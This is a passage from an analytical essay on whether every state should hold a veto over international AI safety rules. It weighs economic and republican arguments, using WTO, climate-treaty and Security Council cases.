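Cai and Guan mainly examine whether these countries could ever agree on a common position. They describe four kinds of state. Most members of the African Union put development first and see AI mainly as a way to improve farming, health care and schools. The Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN balance several sets of outside rules and coordinate through voluntary guidelines. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have enough money or market size to try to shape rules themselves. Pacific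 and Caribbean island states depend heavily on regional organisations and on rules that others have drafted.

Cai and Guan give three reasons why the four are unlikely to form a bloc soon. Their capabilities differ too much. They depend on different suppliers, with some tied to American cloud services and others to Chinese infrastructure. And they want different things from regulation. Cai and Guan think looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing or data in local languages, is more likely.

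The report covers only about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, and it acknowledges that many of its ratings rest on estimates. It was written for a conference in Shanghai and describes China's initiatives warmly. But its finding that developing countries are divided does little to support China's claim to champion them, so there was no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The split vote on resolution 76/234 also supports the finding.

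The sharpest division for a safety treaty is over how much safety countries want. Pakistan, which complains of gatekeeping, also wants firm limits. Geo News reports that Dar told the Council humans must keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. In a 2025 debate mainly about military AI, the country's defence minister called for a ban on applications without meaningful human control (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025)). This November its envoy urged guardrails against an arms race and said that nuclear decisions must stay with humans (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)). Most of this concerns weapons, so Pakistan might still be wary of a general cap on training.

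Barbados has gone further towards general safety measures by co-hosting the Bridgetown summit, which aimed to close the gap between accelerating risks and countries' capacity to handle them (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Türkiye wants a UN convention. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, believes state control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else may create.

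Under a universal veto, Argentina could stop a testing rule that Barbados and Pakistan had both accepted. Barbados could use its own veto to block further rules, but not to get the testing it wanted.

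## The argument that a veto prevents domination

Most of the governments that a veto would protect have not asked for one, so its defenders have to show that it lets weak states stop or reshape rules (premise 3) and that no weaker protection works as well (premise 4). The oldest argument for both premises comes from a theory of taxation.

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wanted to stop parliaments from taxing some people to pay for things that benefited only others. He proposed that members vote on each spending plan together with the taxes to pay for it, and that a plan pass only with nearly everyone's support. If a plan is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost leaves everybody better off, so if nobody can find one, the plan probably isn't worth the money.

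The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a general theory of voting rules on this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). One chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, reports Wicksell's further point that a strict rule can help a plan pass. Some programmes that couldn't win even a majority under ordinary taxes might pass quickly if members had to split the cost in a way that suited everyone.

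### Ten states and one loser

Suppose ten states are considering a common rule on AI testing. Nine would gain 10 each, and the tenth would lose 6 because it would have to close a data centre. Together the ten would be better off by 90 − 6 = 84.

Under majority voting, the rule passes nine to one and the tenth state bears its loss of 6. With a veto, it can block the rule until the others pay it at least 6, in money or perhaps in chips. If each of the nine pays 1 out of its gain of 10, the tenth receives 9 and comes out 3 ahead, while the others keep 9 each.

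A veto also stops measures that do more harm than good. If the tenth state stood to lose 100, the majority would still adopt the rule, even though the ten together would lose 10. With a veto, the nine could offer the tenth at most 90 in compensation, so the rule would fail. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock treat unanimous consent and full compensation as the same test.

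But the tenth state does not have to settle for 9. The other nine are better off with the rule as long as they pay less than 90 in total, so the tenth could demand 9.9 from each.

| Outcome | Each of the nine | Tenth state | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 10 | −6 | 84 |
| Veto, modest payment | 9 | 3 | 84 |
| Veto, hard bargain | 0.1 | 83.1 | 84 |

The total is 84 whenever the rule passes, so the veto only changes how it is divided. Some people would welcome the last row if the tenth state were poor. That row isn't a prediction, though, because the other nine states can refuse to pay more than 6.1, and a poor government may need the money sooner than they need the rule.

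The problem gets worse when all ten have a veto. Each then has what Buchanan and Tullock call a monopoly of an essential resource, its own consent, and can try to get the whole 84 for itself. Buchanan and Tullock expect the rewards to go to whoever is most stubborn and seems least reasonable.

### How a worthwhile deal can fail

Now suppose an eleventh state also has a veto and would lose either 20 or 70 from the rule. Only its own government knows which, and the other states think the two are equally likely. After the nine pay the tenth state 6, they have 84 left to bargain with, so the rule is worth adopting in either case. They make the eleventh state a single offer.

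An offer of 70 always succeeds and leaves the nine with 14. An offer of 20 leaves them with 64 but succeeds only if the eleventh state's loss is 20, so they gain 32 on average. The nine therefore offer 20. Half the time the eleventh state refuses, and the rule fails even though it would have produced a surplus of 14. Asking the eleventh state about its loss doesn't help, because a government that stood to lose only 20 would also say 70.

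Buchanan and Tullock are more hopeful in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. They argue that a refusal leaves the possible gains available and gives the parties information, so rational parties should eventually reach a deal. In the example, the nine would conclude from a refusal that the loss was 70 and return with a better offer. But a government with a loss of 20 could foresee this and refuse the first offer too, unless it would lose something by waiting.

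Suppose all gains, losses and payments are worth a tenth less with each year of delay. A state that would lose 20 is then just willing to take 65 now, because a gain of 45 today is worth the same to it as a gain of 50 next year. The nine do best by offering 65 in the first year and, if that fails, 70 in the second. This leaves them with 15.8 on average, compared with 14 if they offer 70 at once. The deal always happens, but half the time it comes a year late. That delay would be tolerable for most treaties. But a safety measure that must take effect before a developer trains a particular system may have only one chance, in which case the single offer is the better model.

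### The cheapest voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock's general theory weighs two costs. External costs are the losses that a member expects other people's decisions to impose on it. They fall as a rule requires more members to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity, because nobody knowingly accepts a loss. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, along with the value of deals that never happen. They rise slowly at first, since the group can replace a member who asks too much. Near unanimity there is nobody left to turn to, and they rise steeply. The best rule is the one with the lowest sum, as in these invented figures for a group of ten:

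| Votes needed | External costs | Decision costs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| 4 | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| 6 | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| 9 | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Here the group should require eight votes. The important feature is the jump between nine and ten votes, which Buchanan and Tullock illustrate with American towns where the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property can block a change in how someone uses land. An owner who holds out for a fortune may not find enough allies to reach 20 per cent, so he has reason to take a fair offer. He would have much less reason to take it if every owner had a veto.

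The theory supports stricter rules when the possible losses are severe. If the external costs in the table were twenty times as high, unanimity would have the lowest total cost, at 70 against 85 for nine votes. Buchanan and Tullock expect something close to this for decisions that could take away people's property. A defender of the veto can argue that AI rules belong in the same class, because losing access to AI could set a country back for decades. But decision costs include the value lost when deals fail, and a failed safety measure might have averted a catastrophe. If both kinds of cost were twenty times as high, eight votes would again be best.

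The theory may also not fit this case. It assumes that people choose a voting rule without knowing whether they will usually win or lose under it, but Barbados and the United States already know which of them will host leading AI developers. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where permanent coalitions are predictable and one coalition has a clear advantage from the start.

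For such divided groups, they expect both external costs and decision costs to be high, and they recommend doing fewer things collectively. For AI, that would mean a few narrow international rules, such as one on testing frontier models, and each country would decide the rest.

The economic argument supports premise 3 well, because a state can use a veto to get compensation for a loss it would otherwise have to bear. It gives premise 4 weaker support. If an independent assessor could establish that the tenth state would lose 6, a duty to pay it 6 would protect it as well as a veto would, without letting it demand 89. Premise 4 therefore depends on losses that outsiders can't measure, such as lost independence, which the next argument addresses.

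### A power that works without being used

Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even when that power goes unused. The idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which began with defenders of the Roman Republic. In its standard example, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave's comfort depends on his mood, so the slave has to keep him happy. The philosopher Philip Pettit revived this tradition and extended it to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). On his account, a strong country can dominate a weak one without invading it or imposing sanctions.

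Export controls on AI chips fit the republican description of domination fairly well. Washington never enforced the Diffusion Rule's quotas, so the harm to India or Brazil, measured by actual losses, would be close to zero. A republican would say that their supply of chips still depended on a decision in Washington that they could neither contest nor predict. The five countries listed in the November rule avoided complaining about sovereignty. Republicans expect such restraint from governments that depend on someone's goodwill, although a government with no serious complaint would behave the same way.

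A veto is supposed to protect the weaker side even when it isn't cast. If the drafters of a treaty know that Barbados can stop it, they will drop a clause that Barbados would never accept, and Barbados won't have to vote against anything or flatter anyone to get the clause removed. Counting the vetoes that states cast would therefore understate the protection. But a veto over treaties wouldn't cover American export controls, so the clearest case of domination would continue.

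Pettit himself doesn't think vetoes are the remedy. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), he asks what would keep a state from dominating its citizens, and writes that giving each citizen a veto over everything the state does is "clearly infeasible". Vetoes for 193 governments would be less impractical than vetoes for millions of citizens, so his objection applies only partly to international rules.

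Pettit's other reason applies better to AI treaties. Agreeing to enter a relationship doesn't prevent domination inside it. His example is the slave contract of ancient Rome, in which a foreigner might accept slavery more or less voluntarily to live in the city. A small state could likewise join an AI treaty freely and then find that a two-member council was lowering the limit on training every year. A veto would prevent this only if it also covered every later revision, where delay does the most damage.

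Pettit's own answer is that citizens should share control of their state equally enough that nobody has grounds to resent a decision that goes against them. An international version might give small states equal votes on revisions and a court that could strike down unfair ones. These would be hard to build, but no harder in principle than a universal veto.

### Can one small state dominate the rest?

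A veto is itself a power to interfere at will. The hydropower state could block the training cap for a good reason, a bad one or none, and the ninety-nine others would have to keep its government happy. Republicans can't easily condemn this relationship when a large state is in charge and accept it when a small one is.

Buchanan and Tullock answered critics of strict voting rules by distinguishing the power to make a group act, which can impose burdens on others, from the power to block action, which only prevents burdens. On this view, the hydropower state imposes no burden on the ninety-nine by refusing.

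The political scientist Douglas Rae disagreed. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), he treats inaction as one of the policies a group can choose and draws attention to harms that private people do while government policy stays the same. If a developer is about to train a dangerous system, a government that blocks a cap on training leaves everyone else exposed to that system. Although a veto does no harm when it blocks a new burden, it does when it blocks protection from an existing danger.

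Outsiders can also exploit a veto. Alexander Hamilton made a related point about the young United States in a passage that Rae quotes. He imagined the country needing to end a war that its ally wanted to continue. The more votes that peace required, he argued, the easier it would be for the ally to prevent it by "bribes and intrigues". An AI company has no vote in a treaty negotiation, but if every state had a veto, the company could block the treaty by winning over just one government, whichever was cheapest to persuade.

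Defenders can reply that a small state rarely dominates anyone for long because the others can punish it or act without it. This is true if the veto applies within one organisation and the members remain free to make a separate treaty. The objection then only narrows premise 4, since the veto protects its holder without preventing the others from acting. But the argument's conclusion requires every affected state to consent to any international safety measure, which rules out the separate treaty too. The objection succeeds against that kind of veto, because such a veto ends some relations of domination by creating many others.

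### Who knows what a rule will cost

Another defence of the veto is that it gives rule-makers a reason to consult the people who will live under a rule. Those people usually know its drawbacks best, but rule-makers may not ask them unless they have to. Officials in Washington or Beijing, for example, know a lot about chips but very little about how a Haitian hospital uses them. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument for giving ordinary people the vote.

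Drafters can ignore a small state's written comment, but they have to deal with its veto. If the Diffusion Rule had needed Haiti's signature, somebody would probably have noticed that Haiti was in the bottom tier only because of a borrowed weapons list. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could have a similar problem, because its limit on unmonitored chips would apply to universities in countries the drafters may never have considered.

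But a veto makes governments less honest about how much a rule would hurt them. *The Costs of Decision-Making* describes how people hide their true preferences when this can win them a larger share, as the eleventh state does when it claims a loss of 70. A government that can't affect the outcome has less to gain from exaggerating, though the rule's drafters also have less reason to listen to it. Small foreign ministries may also not know how much a rule would hurt their country, particularly when the technology changes every few months.

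Governments also have to judge whether a model is dangerous, and requiring unanimity wastes information. Suppose ten governments assess a dangerous model, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising the danger. If all ten must agree before they can restrict the model, they will do so about 11 per cent of the time, because 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107. If six votes are enough, they will do so about 97 per cent of the time. If the governments are equally good at recognising safe models, the six-vote rule would restrict a safe model about 0.6 per cent of the time.

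One way around this is to vote separately on the danger and the burden. A majority would decide whether the model was dangerous, and a state could use its veto only if the resulting rule did it special harm. This would keep more of the information, though a government could still invent a special harm.

The argument from knowledge gives a good reason to tell affected states about a rule early and to require its drafters to answer them. It doesn't establish premise 4, because a duty to consult and reply could bring out the same facts while giving states less reason to exaggerate. It is unclear whether powerful governments would take such a duty seriously.

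### When nobody can enforce the vote

The comparison so far has assumed that states obey majority decisions, but a sovereign government may ignore a vote it loses. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) models this situation to explain why so many international organisations require unanimity, which ordinary voting theory struggles to do. In the model, no outside authority can make members comply, so a voting rule works only if members find it worthwhile to obey. The 2003 version of the paper found that unanimity was the best rule under a wide range of conditions.

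In an invented example of this calculation, an outvoted state would lose 6 this year by obeying, and staying a member in good standing is worth 2 in each later year. The state values each year's benefit a tenth less than the previous year's, so next year's benefit is worth 1.8 to it now. If it expects the organisation to last indefinitely, its future membership is worth 18, and it obeys. If it expects the organisation to be useful for only three more years, membership is worth about 4.9, and it breaks the rule. A majority gains little by outvoting such a state, so the members may as well look for measures that everyone will accept.

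This may be the best theoretical support for premise 4. AI strengthens it in one way, because governments that think the next few years will decide who leads in AI have little reason to sacrifice anything now for decades of good relations. A cap adopted over the objections of the United States or China would probably achieve very little.

However, this result holds only without outside enforcement, and some AI treaties would have plenty of it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would deny chips to states that don't join, which could give even a government that hated the rules reason to obey them. This argument for unanimity therefore does not apply when small states most need protection, which is when others can force them to comply. When nobody can force them, they already have some protection because they can refuse to cooperate.

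Unanimity among members also differs from the consent of every affected state, because a group of twenty states can decide everything unanimously and still harm a country it never admitted.

### What a veto leaves in place

Because a veto stops change, it protects whatever already exists, including arrangements that are unfair to the weak. In the ten-state example, the tenth state could instead be the United States, and the proposal could be a treaty that requires it to share chips with nine poor countries. Each of the nine would gain 10, and the United States would lose 6. Under a universal veto, the nine would have to pay the United States for its consent.

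*The Rule of Unanimity* gives a domestic example in which a factory's smoke dirties the neighbourhood. Buchanan and Tullock propose taxing the residents to compensate the factory's owners for fitting a filter. Everyone agrees and gains, but the people who breathed the smoke pay for the filter. On the same principle, countries endangered by a training run would have to pay the country that hosted it.

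Rae thinks that a unanimity rule "entitles me to retain my twenty-seventh fur coat" while your sick child goes hungry. He also argues that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. When two parties want incompatible things, at least one will live under an outcome it refused, as Barbados would if it wanted a testing rule that Argentina vetoed. No voting rule can remove this problem, so defenders of unanimity can't claim that it alone respects everybody's consent.

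Wicksell saw part of the difficulty, accepting that just taxation presupposes a just distribution of property. His rule also didn't protect all existing arrangements, because, as Rae points out, it required agreement to continue spending as well as to increase it. An AI treaty could copy this feature, for example by having its limits expire after five years unless all the parties renewed them. Whoever wanted to keep a limit would then have to persuade the others, and any one government could end a useful limit by declining to renew it.

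A defender could reply, more practically, that powerful states write most of the proposals, so a weak state has more to fear from new rules than to hope for from them. A veto is then worth having even if it can only block rules. This is plausible for rules on chip access, but much less so for safety measures, because small states can't restrain frontier developers by themselves. The objection narrows premise 3 without defeating it, because a veto can stop a bad rule or change one whose sponsors still want agreement, but it can't produce a good rule that the AI powers oppose.

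### Governments and people

The Pacific state of Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India has more than 1.4 billion, yet under a universal veto their refusals would count the same. The idea behind this is that states are like persons with a right to run their own lives. International lawyers had long made that comparison when Charles Beitz attacked it in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that a state has no life or welfare apart from its people's, so its independence deserves respect only as far as it serves them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) that the consent of states can't make international law legitimate by itself when many governments don't represent their citizens.

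If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together hold more than a third of them, and Tuvalu would have almost no influence. Tuvalu's citizens also have few ways to be heard internationally except through their government. These are good reasons to give small countries more voting weight than their share of the world's population, but they don't justify letting a country of 10,000 people block a safety measure for everyone else.

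The objection is stronger when the government is a dictatorship. Pettit holds that only states that represent their people have a claim against domination. *The Domination of States* (2016) disagrees, arguing that a foreign power that dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, because it takes away their basic power to decide how to organize themselves politically. If Washington controlled what an autocracy could do with AI, a later democratic government would still be subject to that control. This is a strong reason against bullying a country because its ruler is a dictator, but it does not give that ruler a claim to decide for other countries.

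Beitz and Allen Buchanan therefore refute any argument that derives a veto directly from the equality of states. One can still argue for a veto from the interests of the people in those states, but only by counting everyone's interests, including those of people a veto would leave unprotected.

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, defends state consent but thinks that governments have a duty to help solve urgent moral problems, such as climate change, and may not refuse merely to let others do the work. By that standard, Barbados could refuse an AI rule that would shut down its hospitals, but the hydropower state couldn't refuse one just because its data centre's owner wanted more customers. However, someone other than the refusing government would have to judge its reasons and could overrule the refusal, so the state would no longer have a veto.

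## What blocking power has won for weak states

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best place to check whether vetoes work as their defenders expect. Its 166 members, rich and poor, normally decide by consensus. They may vote when consensus fails, but they have hardly ever done so since the organisation opened in 1995. In principle, this has let even the smallest members block new trade rules.

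In practice, a state needs staff and resolve to object. Only a member present at the meeting can object, and some small countries have no office in Geneva, where the WTO sits. In October 2026 several small delegations complained that they couldn't keep up with the meetings on WTO reform, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). Members also differ in how long they can hold out under pressure. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) concludes that consensus doesn't give members equal influence.

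Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) explains this inequality by distinguishing two ways of bargaining under consensus. In law-based bargaining, governments respect the procedure, so a deal has to leave each of them better off, and they share the gains fairly evenly. In power-based bargaining, strong governments use pressure from outside the rules, such as a threat to close their markets, and weak ones may consent to a deal that leaves them worse off than before. Steinberg finds that governments used law-based bargaining to open trade rounds, the long negotiations that produce new agreements, and power-based bargaining to close them, which is when binding law is made.

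Steinberg argues that powerful states keep the consensus rule because they learn from other countries' objections what those countries will tolerate. From the 1970s, the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, often reached agreement with Canada and Japan before presenting the result to everyone else. Steinberg calls the system "organized hypocrisy" because members profess sovereign equality while powerful states decide most outcomes.

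### How the Uruguay Round ended

The Uruguay Round ran from 1986 to 1994 under the GATT, the trade agreement that came before the WTO. The United States and the European Community wanted new rules on services, foreign investment and intellectual property. Many developing countries expected to lose from these rules. Beder's *Uruguay Round Negotiations* reports that companies in rich countries held about 96 per cent of all patents, so poor countries would mostly be paying to use patents rather than earning from them.

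Refusing the new obligations looked safe, because a country could do so and still benefit from American and European tariff cuts. The GATT's most-favoured-nation rule required each member to offer every other member the lowest tariff it offered anyone. Amending the GATT wouldn't have changed this, because amendments bound only the members that accepted them, and the most-favoured-nation rule could change only by unanimity. Raghavan (1990) reported from Geneva, in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, that some diplomats from developing countries said privately that they would not sign.

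In the spring of 1990, American negotiators devised a four-step plan, which they called "the power play", to get around weak states' blocking power. The European Community agreed to back it that October, according to an account by Steinberg that Beder quotes.

1. Negotiators would combine all the agreements, from tariffs to patents, into one package that each country had to accept or reject as a whole.
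2. The package would contain a new General Agreement, almost identical to the old one but legally separate from it.
3. The United States and the Community would accept the package and withdraw from the old agreement, which would end their duty to give its members their lowest tariffs.
4. They would owe that duty again only to countries that had accepted the whole package.

Governments signed the Uruguay Round package at Marrakesh in April 1994, and nearly all GATT members joined the new WTO. No other country could have vetoed the American and European withdrawal from the GATT, because any member was free to leave. The two strongest members used that freedom to escape their GATT obligations, so other countries gained no leverage by refusing the package.

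Suppose a developing country gains 10 a year from selling to the American and European markets, and new rules would reduce that gain by 4. Under the old agreement, it keeps 10 if it refuses the rules and 6 if it accepts them, so it refuses. Once the United States and Europe have left that agreement, it keeps nothing if it refuses and 6 if it accepts, so it signs, even though this leaves it 4 worse off than before the round.

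The real bargain was less one-sided than this example. Rich countries also promised better access for developing countries' clothing and farm goods, and they did end their textile quotas in 2005. The old arrangement was also worse for developing countries than the example suggests, since the United States was already imposing trade penalties on countries such as India and Thailand over their patent laws. But Michael Finger and Philip Schuler of the World Bank estimated in 1999 that carrying out just three of the package's agreements could cost a poor country $150 million.

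In *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, Steinberg (2009) doubts that anyone could repeat the power play. The United States and the EU have since signed trade agreements with dozens of countries, and those countries would keep their market access even if the WTO disappeared. But this protection lasts only as long as the large partner keeps its word. In 2025 the United States put new tariffs on goods from Australia and Singapore despite its free trade agreements with both.

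The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would use the supply of chips in much the same way.

### Two refusals that worked

The WTO's next round began at Doha in 2001. The EU wanted it to cover investment, competition policy, government purchasing and customs procedures. India secured a condition that talks on these four topics could start only by "explicit consensus", so a member's silence would not count as agreement. When ministers met at Cancún in September 2003, a bloc of about 90 African, Caribbean, Pacific and least-developed countries refused to start them. On the last day, the EU offered to give up investment and competition. African countries still rejected the other two topics, South Korea insisted on all four, and the chair ended the conference. The following year, members dropped investment, competition and government purchasing from the round but kept customs procedures.

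The bloc won because its members could refuse and still keep the access they already had, and the EU was not going to leave the WTO over competition policy. Steinberg adds that developing countries had learned to combine their demands. When a group agrees on only one issue, a rich country can draw away a member by offering it something it wants more. A shared position on many issues makes this harder.

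The same countries had much less success when they wanted something new. At Cancún, Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali asked for an end to the largely American cotton subsidies that depressed the price of their main export. They got a subcommittee and some promises, and most of the subsidies continued. The EU and the United States also pursued their demands in separate trade deals, where a small country negotiating alone has no bloc to support it. Steinberg counts about 400 preferential trade agreements since 1995, and most of the American ones had stronger investment rules than those the bloc had rejected at Cancún.

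India's refusal in 2014 won a more specific concession. The Indian government buys grain from farmers at guaranteed prices and sells it cheaply to the poor. WTO rules treat these purchases as a subsidy and, for most developing countries, limit that subsidy to 10 per cent of the crop's value. Officials calculate the subsidy by comparing the guaranteed price with world prices from 1986–88, so inflation alone can push a scheme over the limit. At Bali in December 2013, ministers approved a Trade Facilitation Agreement to speed up customs procedures, along with a "peace clause" under which members would not bring legal cases against existing food-stock schemes.

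Members had to adopt a protocol by 31 July 2014 to bring the customs agreement into force. India refused, complaining that rich countries had worked only on the customs agreement since Bali and neglected food stocks, according to a briefing for the Parliament of India (2014). It had a few allies, including Cuba and Venezuela. India and the United States reached a deal in November, and all members adopted it on the 27th. The peace clause would now last until members agreed on a permanent solution, and India agreed to the protocol (Raja 2014, *GC adopts decisions on TF, Food Security and post-Bali work program*).

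The gain was modest on paper. Indian media reported that the clause would otherwise have ended in 2017 (Millennium Post's *‘Indian food security concerns addressed’; WTO row resolved*, 2014), while the US Trade Representative said the decision merely clarified what ministers had meant (The Hagstrom Report's *WTO allows developing countries to hold food*). It proved valuable because members missed their 2015 target for a permanent solution and were still discussing the subject in March 2026. India has relied on the clause in the meantime. For 2018–19 it reported about $5 billion of support for a rice crop worth $43.7 billion, or 11.4 per cent of the crop's value.

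India had particular advantages. It was a huge market, the other members badly wanted the customs agreement, and they could accept India's demand without giving up much. The clause covers only schemes that existed in December 2013, so it doesn't protect a poorer country that starts one later.

### One country against 129

In March 2026 India blocked the World Trade Organization (WTO) from adopting an agreement that most of its developing members wanted. The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement would require governments to publish their investment rules and simplify their permits. It doesn't open markets or let investors sue governments, and it binds only the countries that join it. By the time trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 129 members had joined, including Barbados, Nigeria and Pakistan. They wanted to make it part of WTO law, which requires a consensus of all members.

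Türkiye and South Africa had dropped their objections. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that Mozambique, speaking for the African members, and Cameroon asked India to drop its objection too because they hoped for more investment in Africa. India refused on 28 March, and the agreement stayed outside WTO law. Chicken Farmers of Canada's trade newsletter, *Geneva Watch* (2026), puts support at 165 of the 166 members, probably because it counts every member that did not object.

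India hadn't joined the agreement, so it was already exempt. Its veto affected only what other countries could do among themselves, and 94 of the agreement's eventual 131 backers were developing economies. Anyone who defends vetoes as a protection for weak states has to explain why India's refusal should count for more than the support of those 94 economies.

India says it blocked the agreement because plurilateral agreements, which are deals among only some of the members, will erode the consensus that protects everyone. Its commerce minister wanted legal safeguards first. The concern has some merit. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal, who support the agreement, say in St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (2026) that rules adopted by so many countries tend to become global standards, which outsiders can't escape. But they conclude that India would do better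 to join and help shape them. In *WTO’s MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines* (2026), Ajay Srivastava, a former Indian trade official, thinks the block helped to defend consensus but warns India against being seen to stand alone.

In September India finally proposed principles for the safeguards it wanted. *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (Trade β Blog, 2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India was softening its position or just trying to look cooperative. If members turn the principles into rules that protect non-participants, which could take years, India's block will have won something for other weak states too. But 66 members decided at Yaoundé to start applying a separate agreement on electronic commerce without waiting for the WTO to adopt it, so a veto at the WTO may only determine whether an agreement is inside or outside the organization.

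Refusal had a different effect on another item at Yaoundé, the promise not to charge customs duties on digital transmissions such as downloaded books. Members had agreed to it repeatedly since 1998, and it needed consensus to continue. The United States wanted to make it permanent, several developing countries wanted to keep the option of taxing digital imports, and it lapsed on 30 March. Because the promise would expire unless members renewed it, the objectors could get the change they wanted by refusing. But the deadlock hurt others. The United States had tied much of the conference to its demand, participants told Kanth, and plans for WTO reform stalled. So did a decision to let the poorest countries keep their special treatment for longer after their incomes rise (IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*).

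### When the others go around an objector

The nearly 200 parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. At Copenhagen in December 2009, President Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main terms of an accord. It aimed to keep global warming below 2°C and promised poor countries $100 billion a year by 2020. When the accord reached the full conference, a handful of countries objected, including Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela.

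The states that objected to the 2009 Copenhagen Accord had different reasons. Tuvalu, which rising seas may make uninhabitable, wanted a limit of 1.5°C and a binding treaty. Others mainly objected to the way a few leaders had written the text. The Maldives, an island state in the same danger as Tuvalu, begged the conference to accept it. The objectors prevented its adoption, and the parties only "took note" of it, which gave it no legal force. More than 140 countries still associated themselves with it later, and in 2010 the United States withheld climate aid from two that had opposed it, about $3 million from Bolivia and $2.5 million from Ecuador.

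A year later, at Cancún, an official text included most of the accord's content and a new climate fund. Only Bolivia objected, because it considered the text far too weak and wanted to limit warming to about 1°C. The Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus didn't give one delegation a right of veto, and declared the text adopted. Bolivia talked of going to the International Court of Justice but never did.

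Overruling a strong country has more serious consequences than overruling a weak one. At the UN climate talks in Doha in 2012, the Qatari chair adopted decisions over Russia's objection. The following June, Russia and two allies blocked the agenda of one of the climate convention's two permanent committees throughout a two-week session. Bolivia had the same legal complaint, but it couldn't impose similar consequences on the countries that ignored it.

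Neither climate case shows a veto protecting the weak, because Bolivia and Tuvalu wanted stronger action, which no veto could give them.

### What a vote is worth

A government with a valuable vote may be able to sell it. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) looked for signs of this in American aid from 1946 to 2001. The Council's ten non-permanent members serve two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker compared the aid each country received during its term with the aid it received before and after. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as poverty or an alliance with Washington.

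American aid to a developing country elected to the UN Security Council rose by an average of 59 per cent during its term, and aid from the UN rose by 8 per cent. This was about $16 million more a year from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. In years when the Council was most in the news, the increases were $45 million and $8 million. Aid fell back when the country left the Council.

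The study doesn't document anybody buying a particular vote, and some of the money may have bought general goodwill. But the timing is hard to explain if votes played no part. Washington could also punish governments for their votes. After Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq in 1990, an American diplomat told its ambassador that this was the most expensive "no" he would ever cast, and the United States cut off about $70 million in aid.

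The extra aid compensates weak states for their consent, but a later study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith suggests that their citizens gain little. Over their two-year term and the two years after it, elected members' economies shrank by 3.5 per cent relative to those of comparable countries. They also became less democratic and restricted the press more. The harm was worst in countries that weren't democracies, perhaps because the aid helped their rulers stay in power. Elected members aren't a random sample of countries, so some hidden difference may explain part of the gap.

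A vote on AI could be worth far more than $16 million to a government or a company, especially if a single veto could stop a treaty.

### Leverage without a vote

Some weak states have things that AI developers or their governments need, whatever the voting rule. The hydropower state has a data centre whose 10,000 chips cost the foreign owner about $310 million, at $500,000 for sixteen H100s. Before construction, the host has to compete with many other countries for the investment. Afterwards, the owner can't move the building or the power line, so the host can ask for more, perhaps a share of the computing for its universities. But the chips are most of the value, and the owner can fly them out or decline to replace them. A host that pushes hard may get a better deal on this data centre but lose later investment.

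Mineral deposits cannot be moved, so the states that hold them can restrict supply. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price of cobalt more than doubled within the year. Indonesia, the largest producer of nickel, banned exports of raw ore in 2020 to make companies refine it locally. The EU won a WTO case against the ban in 2022, but Indonesia appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case, and kept the ban.

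Both countries won money or factories, but neither won influence over other countries' rules. Cobalt would give little leverage over AI anyway, because data centres use it mainly in backup batteries, and manufacturers can make batteries without it. China had more leverage with rare earths in 2025 because buyers couldn't quickly replace them.

An irreplaceable product can bring a country more pressure as well as more influence, and the country may not be able to resist that pressure if it relies on its customers for protection. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let a licence to ship one of these machines to China lapse.

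Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics is more optimistic about countries between the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), she calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with technical ability and enough freedom to work with both sides. She argues that even developers can't fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and that the two powers can't easily check each other's claims. They therefore have to rely on audits and certificates, which gives influence to whoever can issue ones that both sides trust.

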